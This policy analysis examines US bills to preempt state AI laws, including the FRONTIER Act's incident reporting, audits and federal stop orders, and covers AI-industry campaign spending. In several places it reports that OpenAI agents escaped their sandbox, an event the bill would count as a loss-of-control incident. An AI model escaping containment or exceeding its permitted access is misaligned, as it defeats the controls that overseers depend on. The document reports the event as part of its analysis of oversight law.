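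Obernolte had backed the 2025 freeze on state AI laws. He spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Trahan, who favored stricter oversight, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos announcement had motivated her. Two more members from each party joined them in releasing the draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In an op-ed summarized in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued that an AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

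### Federal duties in the June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) closely follows the state frontier laws. It uses their compute threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, with the same minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, though the harm need not come from a single incident. As in the state laws, the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

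Those companies would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a report with each new model and tell CAISI about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were at risk. The draft defines an incident much more broadly than the states do. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that phrase could cover every successful jailbreak, which would overwhelm CAISI with reports.

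The fines could also be much larger. The maximum is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue that ignored the law for 30 days could owe $30 million, or 6 percent of that revenue. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law if they had signed up to receive the reports.

The audits go furthest beyond state law. Every six months, a large developer would need an audit from an independent verification organization licensed by CAISI. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, while the federal auditors would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The draft considers safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. No state frontier law sets such a standard for acceptable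 risk. The standard is lenient for very useful models, because large expected benefits could justify a considerable chance of disaster.

Bullock expects auditors in Illinois, whom developers will choose and pay, to compete by being undemanding. He thinks licensing would prevent this. Under the draft, CAISI would write rules on auditors' independence and revoke the license of any auditor that approved inadequate safeguards. But a licensed auditor, even a careless one, would be immune from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe unless they could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

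The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to run all this, and would let it charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Beyond frontier safety, the draft would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and would require large developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work.

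The sections on CAISI, transparency, audits and preemption would all expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Preemption would start at once, but companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire an auditor, and CAISI would have six months to set up incident reporting. So for most of the first year, California could not enforce its requirement for a safety framework, and no federal requirement would have replaced it. Audits would cover about two of the three years of preemption.

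A shared expiry date would give both sides a reason to negotiate a new law, since companies would want to prevent the return of state laws and safety advocates would want to keep the audits. But Congress could extend a temporary ban without improving the rules that came with it, as it did for years with the ban on internet taxes that the freeze's author had cited as a precedent.

### Bullock's case for fixing the draft

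Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI anyone had proposed, but concludes that enacting it as written would do more harm than good. He supports the framework because it would let the federal government do what states cannot. xAI's cursory safety framework satisfies California's SB 53, and nobody can make the company write a better one, whereas the Commerce Department could set minimum standards. He also argues that regulators need years to build expertise, and that the government should start before a crisis forces it to improvise, as it did when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5. He concedes that all of this depends on a Commerce Department whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has shown skepticism about AI safety.

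He objects to one sentence, which would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development covers everything a developer does before deployment, including setting the goals of training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Generally applicable laws, common-law injury claims, and rules on what happens once a model is in use would survive.

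No federal statute has used the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no direct precedent on what it means. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, whatever it claims to regulate. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a rule for slaughterhouses, since otherwise any state could regulate slaughterhouses by regulating sales. By the same reasoning, a rule on a finished chatbot might count as a rule on development if the company could obey it only by retraining the model.

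On this reading, the preemption reaches far beyond SB 53 and the laws modeled on it. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly override Colorado's new law on automated decisions, California's law on training data, and the Texas AI law, which among other things prohibits developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also override state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's, and the draft has no child safety rules to replace them. He worries even more about losing future state laws, because states have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI rules, and the risks will grow while states cannot act.

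Bullock acknowledges that a few commentators read the bill more narrowly, as preempting only the three frontier safety laws. He would consider that a fair trade, because stronger federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents would replace state rules on the same subjects. He urged the sponsors to write that limit into the text, and predicted that many opponents would then support the bill or stay neutral.

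Other critics rejected the trade itself. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". House Democrats' AI commission complained that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". In June, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers doubted the draft could get out of committee, given opposition from members of Congress and parts of the industry.

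### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23 as H.R. 9925, keeping only the frontier safety rules. The bill divides companies into three groups by size.

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, federal registration |
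| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Licensed assessors, with a report at least every six months |

Fewer companies would therefore face the assessments of whether their safeguards are adequate. A lab that spent $5 billion on AI but earned less than $50 million in three years would have only the basic duties, even if its model was the most dangerous on the market. Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to dangerous models that become cheaper to train.

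The improved definition of an incident drops the vague reference to failed safeguards but still counts theft of weights and loss of control, even without any injury. It would have covered the OpenAI agents that escaped their sandbox that month. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

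Other parts of the bill got weaker. It drops the money for CAISI and gives the center's licensing role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no new funding beyond registration fees. The June draft protected only whistleblowers who reported violations of federal law, and Bullock had called for broader protection. The new bill has no whistleblower section, though state protections would probably survive because they fall outside its preemption clause.

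Bullock had also complained that a developer could ignore its auditor's advice. Under the new bill, a developer must answer each recommendation in writing within 14 days, and the assessor must then give an opinion on the answer. Rejecting the advice is still not a listed violation.

If the danger were imminent, however, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to stop training, releasing or internally using the model. An assessor who found such a danger would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new written finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

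This power is stronger than the one in Anthropic's framework, because the Secretary could act on his own assessment of the risk. The bill also provides less judicial review than Anthropic wanted. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary made it final. The government's suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a suspension of the same length under this bill could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it.

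The bill would at least make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out using export controls for that purpose. But officials who cited a lesser security concern could argue that the limit did not apply to them.

### Section 9(b) and the missing sunset

The FRONTIER Act drops the three-year sunset, so neither its preemption nor its federal duties would expire. States would get their power back only if Congress changed the law, and Congress would have no deadline to revisit the subject.

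In exchange, the preemption is far narrower. Under Section 9(b), states may not adopt or enforce any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about risk, audits and other outside assessments, and incident reporting. The section defines each area in terms of catastrophic risk or serious safety incidents. The clause targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Bullock had said he would accept a trade close to this one.

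Four savings clauses follow. States could still enforce:

- general laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for companies and people who use AI, including under civil rights, privacy and consumer protection law
- laws protecting minors from harm caused by AI
- rules on the state's own purchase and use of AI

The word "new" in Section 9(b) is ambiguous. If it means obligations that a state adds after Congress acts, SB 53 could stay in force. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal law, the existing state laws would be preempted, as the sponsors intend. The ban on enforcing as well as adopting such laws supports the sponsors' reading, but a court would have to settle the question.

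The clause covers disclosure, auditing and reporting, but it does not mention the strictest state requirements, such as making developers able to shut their models down or banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Both were in California's vetoed SB 1047. Read literally, the clause would stop a state from requiring a safety report but not from banning a model's release, provided the state did not require an outside body to approve the model. Companies would surely argue that such a ban obstructs the federal scheme.

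The sponsors defended the bill as precise. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in Obernolte's release that it covered only the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the June draft so that criticism could improve it, and that "that process worked". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step, but wanted one that could pass before the Congress ended. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and no sponsors beyond the original six.

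### Trahan's federal floor

On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published a new outline that replaces Section 9(b) with floor preemption, under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal bill but not weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reported the change but did not report an endorsement from Obernolte, who had built the earlier versions around a uniform national standard. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

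Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, so the federal deadline of 72 hours would replace its own. New York and Illinois already use 72 hours, but they count theft of a model's weights as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act counts it even without such harm. If a court compared each provision separately, their deadlines would match the federal rule and their definitions would be less protective. If it compared whole laws, Illinois could argue that its law is stricter in some ways, such as its whistleblower protections, and should remain fully in force.

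By expressly keeping stricter state laws, a floor would also help states answer the Justice Department's claim that those laws burden interstate commerce.

### Three invented state laws

Suppose a state passes three laws. The first requires frontier developers to report safety incidents within 24 hours. The second prohibits chatbots offered to minors from encouraging self-harm. The third requires both employers and software developers to test AI hiring tools for discrimination.

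| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Trahan's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour incident reports | Falls for models in development, unclear for released ones; ends after three years | Falls, with no end date | Stays |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Probably stays, unless only retraining would satisfy it | Stays | Stays |
| Bias tests for hiring tools | Employers' duty usually stays; developers' duty probably falls | Probably stays | Probably stays |

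The June draft protects rules on activities "upon or after" deployment, so the state could argue that it may demand quick reports about models already on sale. That argument would not cover a model that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did. The FRONTIER Act would bar the state's reporting rule in both cases, because incident reporting is one of the act's three areas and it covers both development and release. The state's attorney general could still sign up to receive the federal reports. Under Trahan's floor, the 24-hour deadline would stand because it is shorter than 72 hours, and companies would probably apply it everywhere instead of running a separate process for one state.

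Whether the June draft would preempt the chatbot law would depend on how a company could comply. The law would regulate a product in use if the company could comply by filtering the chatbot's answers or checking users' ages, but it might count as a regulation of development if the company could comply only by changing how it trained the model. A company would therefore have an incentive to tell a court that filters do not work. The FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute by exempting laws that protect minors, regardless of which company they bind or how it complies.

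Under the June draft, states could apply the hiring law to an employer that buys a tool and tests the results, because the employer is using AI. But a vendor that tests the model before selling it would be developing AI, because the draft defines development to include evaluation before deployment. An employer that fine-tunes a model on its own hiring records would also count as a developer, so it could avoid a duty that applies to a competitor using the same model unmodified.

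Discrimination in hiring is not a catastrophic risk, so Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act does not preempt any of the hiring law. The savings clause for civil rights and similar laws applies only if a state puts no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release, so a vendor could argue that Congress meant to forbid such obligations. The better reading is that the condition narrows the savings clause without expanding what the Act preempts, but deleting the condition would save the states a lawsuit. Trahan's outline would probably produce the same results for the chatbot and hiring laws if her final text keeps the savings clauses.

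### Governors, legislators and the industry's reply

State officials have argued for a division much like this one. Besides a letter from 203 state lawmakers, the National Governors Association published recommendations on November 22. The bipartisan group wants Washington to handle national and international risks and states to keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The June draft would have conflicted with that position because it threatened state laws on hiring and chatbots, but the FRONTIER Act largely fits it. The governors' position therefore leaves more room for a federal ceiling on frontier safety than Trahan's new outline does.

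*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel in Washington where the two sides met. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose safety bill the White House had opposed, accepted federal control of catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to a three-year preemption period, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". The June draft set that period, but the bill now before Congress has no end date, which makes his objection stronger.

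Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the coming session. Under the FRONTIER Act, Utah could not require the bill's safety plans or incident reports, but could probably keep its protections for whistleblowers and children. Under Trahan's floor, the 15-day reporting deadline in this year's version would be preempted because it is too weak.

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied that companies need one standard for all 50 states. He pointed to a conflict between online safety laws, some of which make companies verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it. He warned that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. These are reasonable complaints about rules on the use of AI, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states. They are weaker as an argument about frontier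 safety, where the state laws overlap heavily and apply mainly to very large companies. Broadband Breakfast noted that the association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill in July.

Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve any direct conflict under ordinary preemption rules, without a clause overriding state law. If the federal rules were strict enough, states would have little reason to add their own, and companies would get most of the uniformity that Schruers wants, but they would first have to accept much stricter rules.

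### Prospects in a Democratic Congress

In January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers, this time as a member of the majority. A broad freeze like the one proposed in 2025 now has very little chance of passing, because Republicans could not pass one when they controlled both chambers and will no longer decide what reaches the floor.

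A federal floor is not much easier to enact. Democrats would need at least four Republican votes under the Senate's usual 60-vote rule, and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws, and a floor would protect the strictest of them. Democrats could offer him a ceiling limited to frontier safety, roughly the FRONTIER Act, in return for stronger federal duties. But their leaders opposed even a three-year version in June.

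The Democrats also haven't settled who would write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader on December 1, defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee.

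The elections strengthened the states. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. More state laws would make a national standard more valuable to companies and could persuade some to accept federal duties they now resist. They would also give Democrats in Congress more state protections to defend.

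## Political spending and what the companies stand to gain

While Congress considered these bills, AI companies, executives and investors spent heavily on the elections for the next Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put their giving to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits at more than $180 million by late September. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Campaign filings show who gave money and which candidates it helped, but not why, so any account of motives is an inference from what donors say and what their proposals would do.

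### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that they hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who favor regulation and rewarding friendly ones in both parties.

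The super PAC network Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The network's first television ad for Gober did not mention AI, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

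In April the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its federal filings show that it had received only about $76 million by October 14, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that a16z and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, contributed $50 million and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, contributed $25 million. These contributions therefore make up nearly all of the $76 million.

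The group's biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

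The money may not have decided the race. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher had been the favorite and had received $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that leading a push for regulation will make them a target. On that view, Leading the Future could gain even if Bores lost to someone with similar opinions.

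### The November results

Both networks largely avoided competitive races in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

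Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 won, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, and 10 won, according to a Bloomberg tally in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects its preference for safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act.

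Winning candidates did not always share their backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation. It also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

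By then the group's donors were pulling back. The Brockmans abandoned a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, an aide to the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving, and the group reported no new donations in the third quarter. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Anthropic's and Meta's giving

Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network. Anthropic (2026) wrote in July, when it announced the second half of that sum, that the nonprofit could not use either donation to influence an election. The restriction has a limited effect, because money for public education can free other donations for campaigns. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. Dario Amodei's personal $1 million gift to its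 super PAC had no such restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic also set up a conventional PAC, which is funded by employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year and gives to both parties.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Anthropic was its largest known donor, but Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who co-leads the group, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had also given. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June to oppose Leading the Future as well, with money from current and former OpenAI employees and a former a16z partner.

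Meta concentrated on the states. It put $45 million into a super PAC that can work in several states and $20 million into one for California, according to *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026). It later set up two more, one for each party, and began spending in Texas and Illinois. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, said "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened innovation, Quartz (2025) reported. Meta had also supported the 2025 freeze, but friendly state legislators would be useful to the company if Congress never overrode the states.

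### Company positions and the groups' campaigns

| Donor | What the company says it wants | What the funded group campaigns for |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Mandatory federal testing and audits, with state rules on frontier safety preempted | Leading the Future: light regulation under one national rulebook |
| a16z and its founders | Rules on the use of AI, with few on its development | Leading the Future: the same |
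| Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Binding federal duties, and no preemption without them | Public First: stronger safeguards, and no preemption without adequate ones |
| Meta | An end to the patchwork | Its own super PACs: state candidates friendly to AI |

The gap is widest for OpenAI. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had not donated to any super PAC, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that no outside group spoke for it. It also denied directing Leading the Future or having any visibility into its operations. Hashim and Irwin write that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, helped found the group. He may not have controlled it afterward, but his role makes the separation less complete than OpenAI's statement suggests. Two days after OpenAI published that statement, Altman said that he planned no donations himself,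 but that if competitors used money "to gang up on us, we have to be able to fight back" (Birnbaum, *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*, 2026).

Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. Leading the Future replied that it wants members of Congress who will advance a "strong, responsible" national framework. Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation".

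The record partly supports that reply. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Leading the Future supports the final RAISE Act, which OpenAI also treats as a model, and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. But the group also funded candidates such as Julia Letlow in Louisiana, who campaigned against "heavy-handed" AI regulation. OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing will need votes from members of Congress like her.

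Anthropic's public position closely matches that of Public First Action, which it funds. In February, Anthropic (2026) listed opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" among their shared aims. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington adopted a comprehensive approach. Both networks can therefore accept one national standard, but they disagree about how much it should require.

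### Lower compliance costs

Companies most often justify preemption by the cost of following many different state laws. A federal ceiling would reduce that cost. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would leave frontier developers with one federal system for incident reports instead of three state ones.

The cost of complying with differing state laws is a weak explanation for what OpenAI and Anthropic propose. The three state frontier laws already overlap, and both companies want federal duties that would cost more to meet than California's. OpenAI also endorsed Illinois's audit requirement. The explanation fits much better for companies that sell AI tools to employers, lenders and consumers, because state laws on those uses vary more.

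CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, estimates that preempting state AI laws would produce $600 billion in federal savings from 2026 through 2035. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) explains the two-part calculation by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener.

The smaller part is $39 billion in savings on federal contracts. The federal government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services, or roughly $1.3 trillion over ten years. Wagener took a CCIA finding that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive, then assumed that preemption would raise AI use among contractors by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent productivity gain, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. He offered no evidence for the 20 percent, and he assumed that contractors would pass on the whole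 gain in lower prices.

The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener started with a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $659 billion that year. He phased the gain in evenly, which adds up to about $3.2 trillion over the decade, and multiplied that total by 17.3 percent, the usual ratio of federal revenue to GDP.

Wagener mistakenly credits preemption with everything AI is expected to add to the economy, because his table compares GDP "with federal preemption" to a baseline without any of the AI gain. Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of preemption, and it published the forecast two months after the Senate had rejected the freeze. Wagener himself claims only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten years. If state laws would otherwise reduce the gain by a tenth, preemption would bring in about $56 billion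 in extra revenue, and if they would not reduce it at all, there would be no extra revenue.

An earlier version shows how much the total depends on such choices. In May 2025, while the House was passing the freeze, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the savings at up to $269 billion. Wagener assumed a 25 percent productivity gain in that version, which led to larger contract savings of $65 billion. But he held the GDP gain at $120 billion a year instead of letting it grow, which produced only $204 billion in revenue. The total more than doubled in six months because he changed the method and the forecast, not because state rules had become more burdensome.

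Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the freeze, cites a different figure, the Common Sense Institute's projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its original AI Act. The projection covers the effects of one strict law, not the cost of differences among state laws. No independent economist appears to have published an estimate of what those differences cost. A federal law with the same duties as Colorado's original act would impose similar costs everywhere. Colorado also replaced the act before it took effect.

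The number of AI bills introduced in the states is a poor measure of what companies stand to gain from preemption, because many bills never become law. In CCIA's own data for 2025, New York legislators introduced 131 AI bills and enacted five, and Massachusetts legislators introduced 54 and enacted none.

### Connecticut's SB 5

The CCIA also fights state bills one at a time. Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, sets safeguards for AI in employment, consumer systems and online platforms for young people. The association opposed it at a committee hearing on March 4, 2026, but the legislature passed it on May 1 with support from both parties. Six days later Kyle Sepe, the CCIA's state policy manager, asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto it. Sepe warned that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast, but Lamont signed it.

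Sepe's objection would apply to almost any state law that differs from its neighbors', whether or not the law is good. Connecticut could have answered it by copying another state's law, but the CCIA would probably have objected to a copy of a strict law too, because it wants rules that are light as well as uniform. The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the White House's March framework but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

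The FRONTIER Act would do little for the CCIA. Its savings clauses would leave most of Connecticut's SB 5 intact, because that law deals with jobs, consumers and children rather than catastrophic risk. The association would need much broader preemption, closer to the 2025 freeze, to avoid fighting such bills in every state.

### The race with China

Supporters of preemption also argue that state laws could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. President Trump wrote in November 2025 that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us". Leading the Future's first ad for Gober promised technology investment "so we can defeat China". Florida governor Ron DeSantis criticized the preemption campaign, calling taking power away from the states "a subsidy to Big Tech" (CFO Dive, 2025).

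Supporting the claim requires showing that state laws delay American models or their adoption long enough to matter against a lead of months. Neither Trump nor the CCIA has offered an estimate of any such delay. The state frontier laws require no approval before release, and only California's is in force. The best-documented delays to American models in 2026 had other causes. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 for 18 days, OpenAI paused work on Astra after its agents escaped, and Anthropic chose to postpone a training run.

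*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, argues that China has kept catching up in AI while regulating it more heavily than the United States does at the national level. This is good evidence that a country can regulate AI and still advance, but weaker evidence about the effects of a patchwork of state laws, since China's rules are national.

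The argument would be stronger against a law that could stop a release, such as SB 1047, or against conflicting duties that slowed the use of AI across the economy. It also supports other policies at least as clearly as it supports preemption. Anthropic, which shares the concern about China, asks for tighter controls on chips and for action against distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

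### A friendlier venue

Companies might prefer Congress because it is less likely than a state legislature to pass strict rules. A preemption clause would make that advantage last, especially if, like the FRONTIER Act's, it had no sunset. Once Congress had barred states from adding duties, anyone who wanted stricter duties would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes".

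OpenAI's record fits this explanation only in part. The company asked for federal preemption in 2025, when few federal duties had been proposed, and it still wants a ceiling on state frontier rules. But when Congress stalled, it turned to reverse federalism, asked California to toughen SB 53, and endorsed four more California bills. Federal policy has not always favored developers either. For example, the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models. Meta's spending in state races also suggests that companies seek influence wherever lawmakers are writing rules.

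Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's apparent contradictions are explained by "who holds the pen". On this view, the company accepts regulation from any government as long as it helps write the text. That would explain why it drafted its own amendment to SB 53. But almost any position a company takes, including a sincere attempt to improve a law, could be read this way.

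### Protection from liability

Part of the motive, reducing legal risk, is on record. Wagener lists "higher legal risk premiums" among the costs that preemption would remove, and mentions individuals' right to sue and a "hostile state attorney general". OpenAI asked for "liability protections including preemption" in 2025, and in April 2026 it backed a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophes.

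The provision that would help AI companies most, in the White House's March framework, would stop states from penalizing a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. The 2025 freeze might have gone further. A memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that it would "shield AI companies from all accountability under state law". Opponents of the freeze read it that way, but supporters disputed this.

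The companies' later proposals count against this explanation. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would get no immunity or legal presumption in state lawsuits for following the federal law. OpenAI opposed blanket safe harbors in June, and in August it endorsed California's chatbot law for children, which increases its legal exposure while Adam Raine's parents are suing it. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law over harm to minors. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would probably not have stopped them, because it leaves general consumer laws and laws protecting minors in place.

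### Rules that keep out smaller rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation to serve itself. One way is through fixed compliance costs, which take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If an audit program cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.04 percent of one earning $50 billion. The repeated outside assessments in the FRONTIER Act and in Anthropic's framework could have this effect. Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body raises a related concern, because the large labs would provide most of its money.

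The thresholds are the best evidence against the claim that the proposed rules are meant to hold back smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed assessors only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Anthropic denied in February that it was trying to hold back smaller developers, and wrote that good policy "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Anthropic's framework would still cover a lab that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research even if it had no sales, so a well-funded newcomer would bear the full cost of compliance before earning anything.

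Andreessen Horowitz, the largest donor to Leading the Future, says it wants to protect startups, but it invests in OpenAI as well as in small AI companies. A light national rule would suit both, while strict rules with high thresholds would burden OpenAI and spare most of the startups.

Exempting small labs from the tests might not protect them, because customers might prefer models that appear to have federal approval. The administration's voluntary testing carries the same risk.
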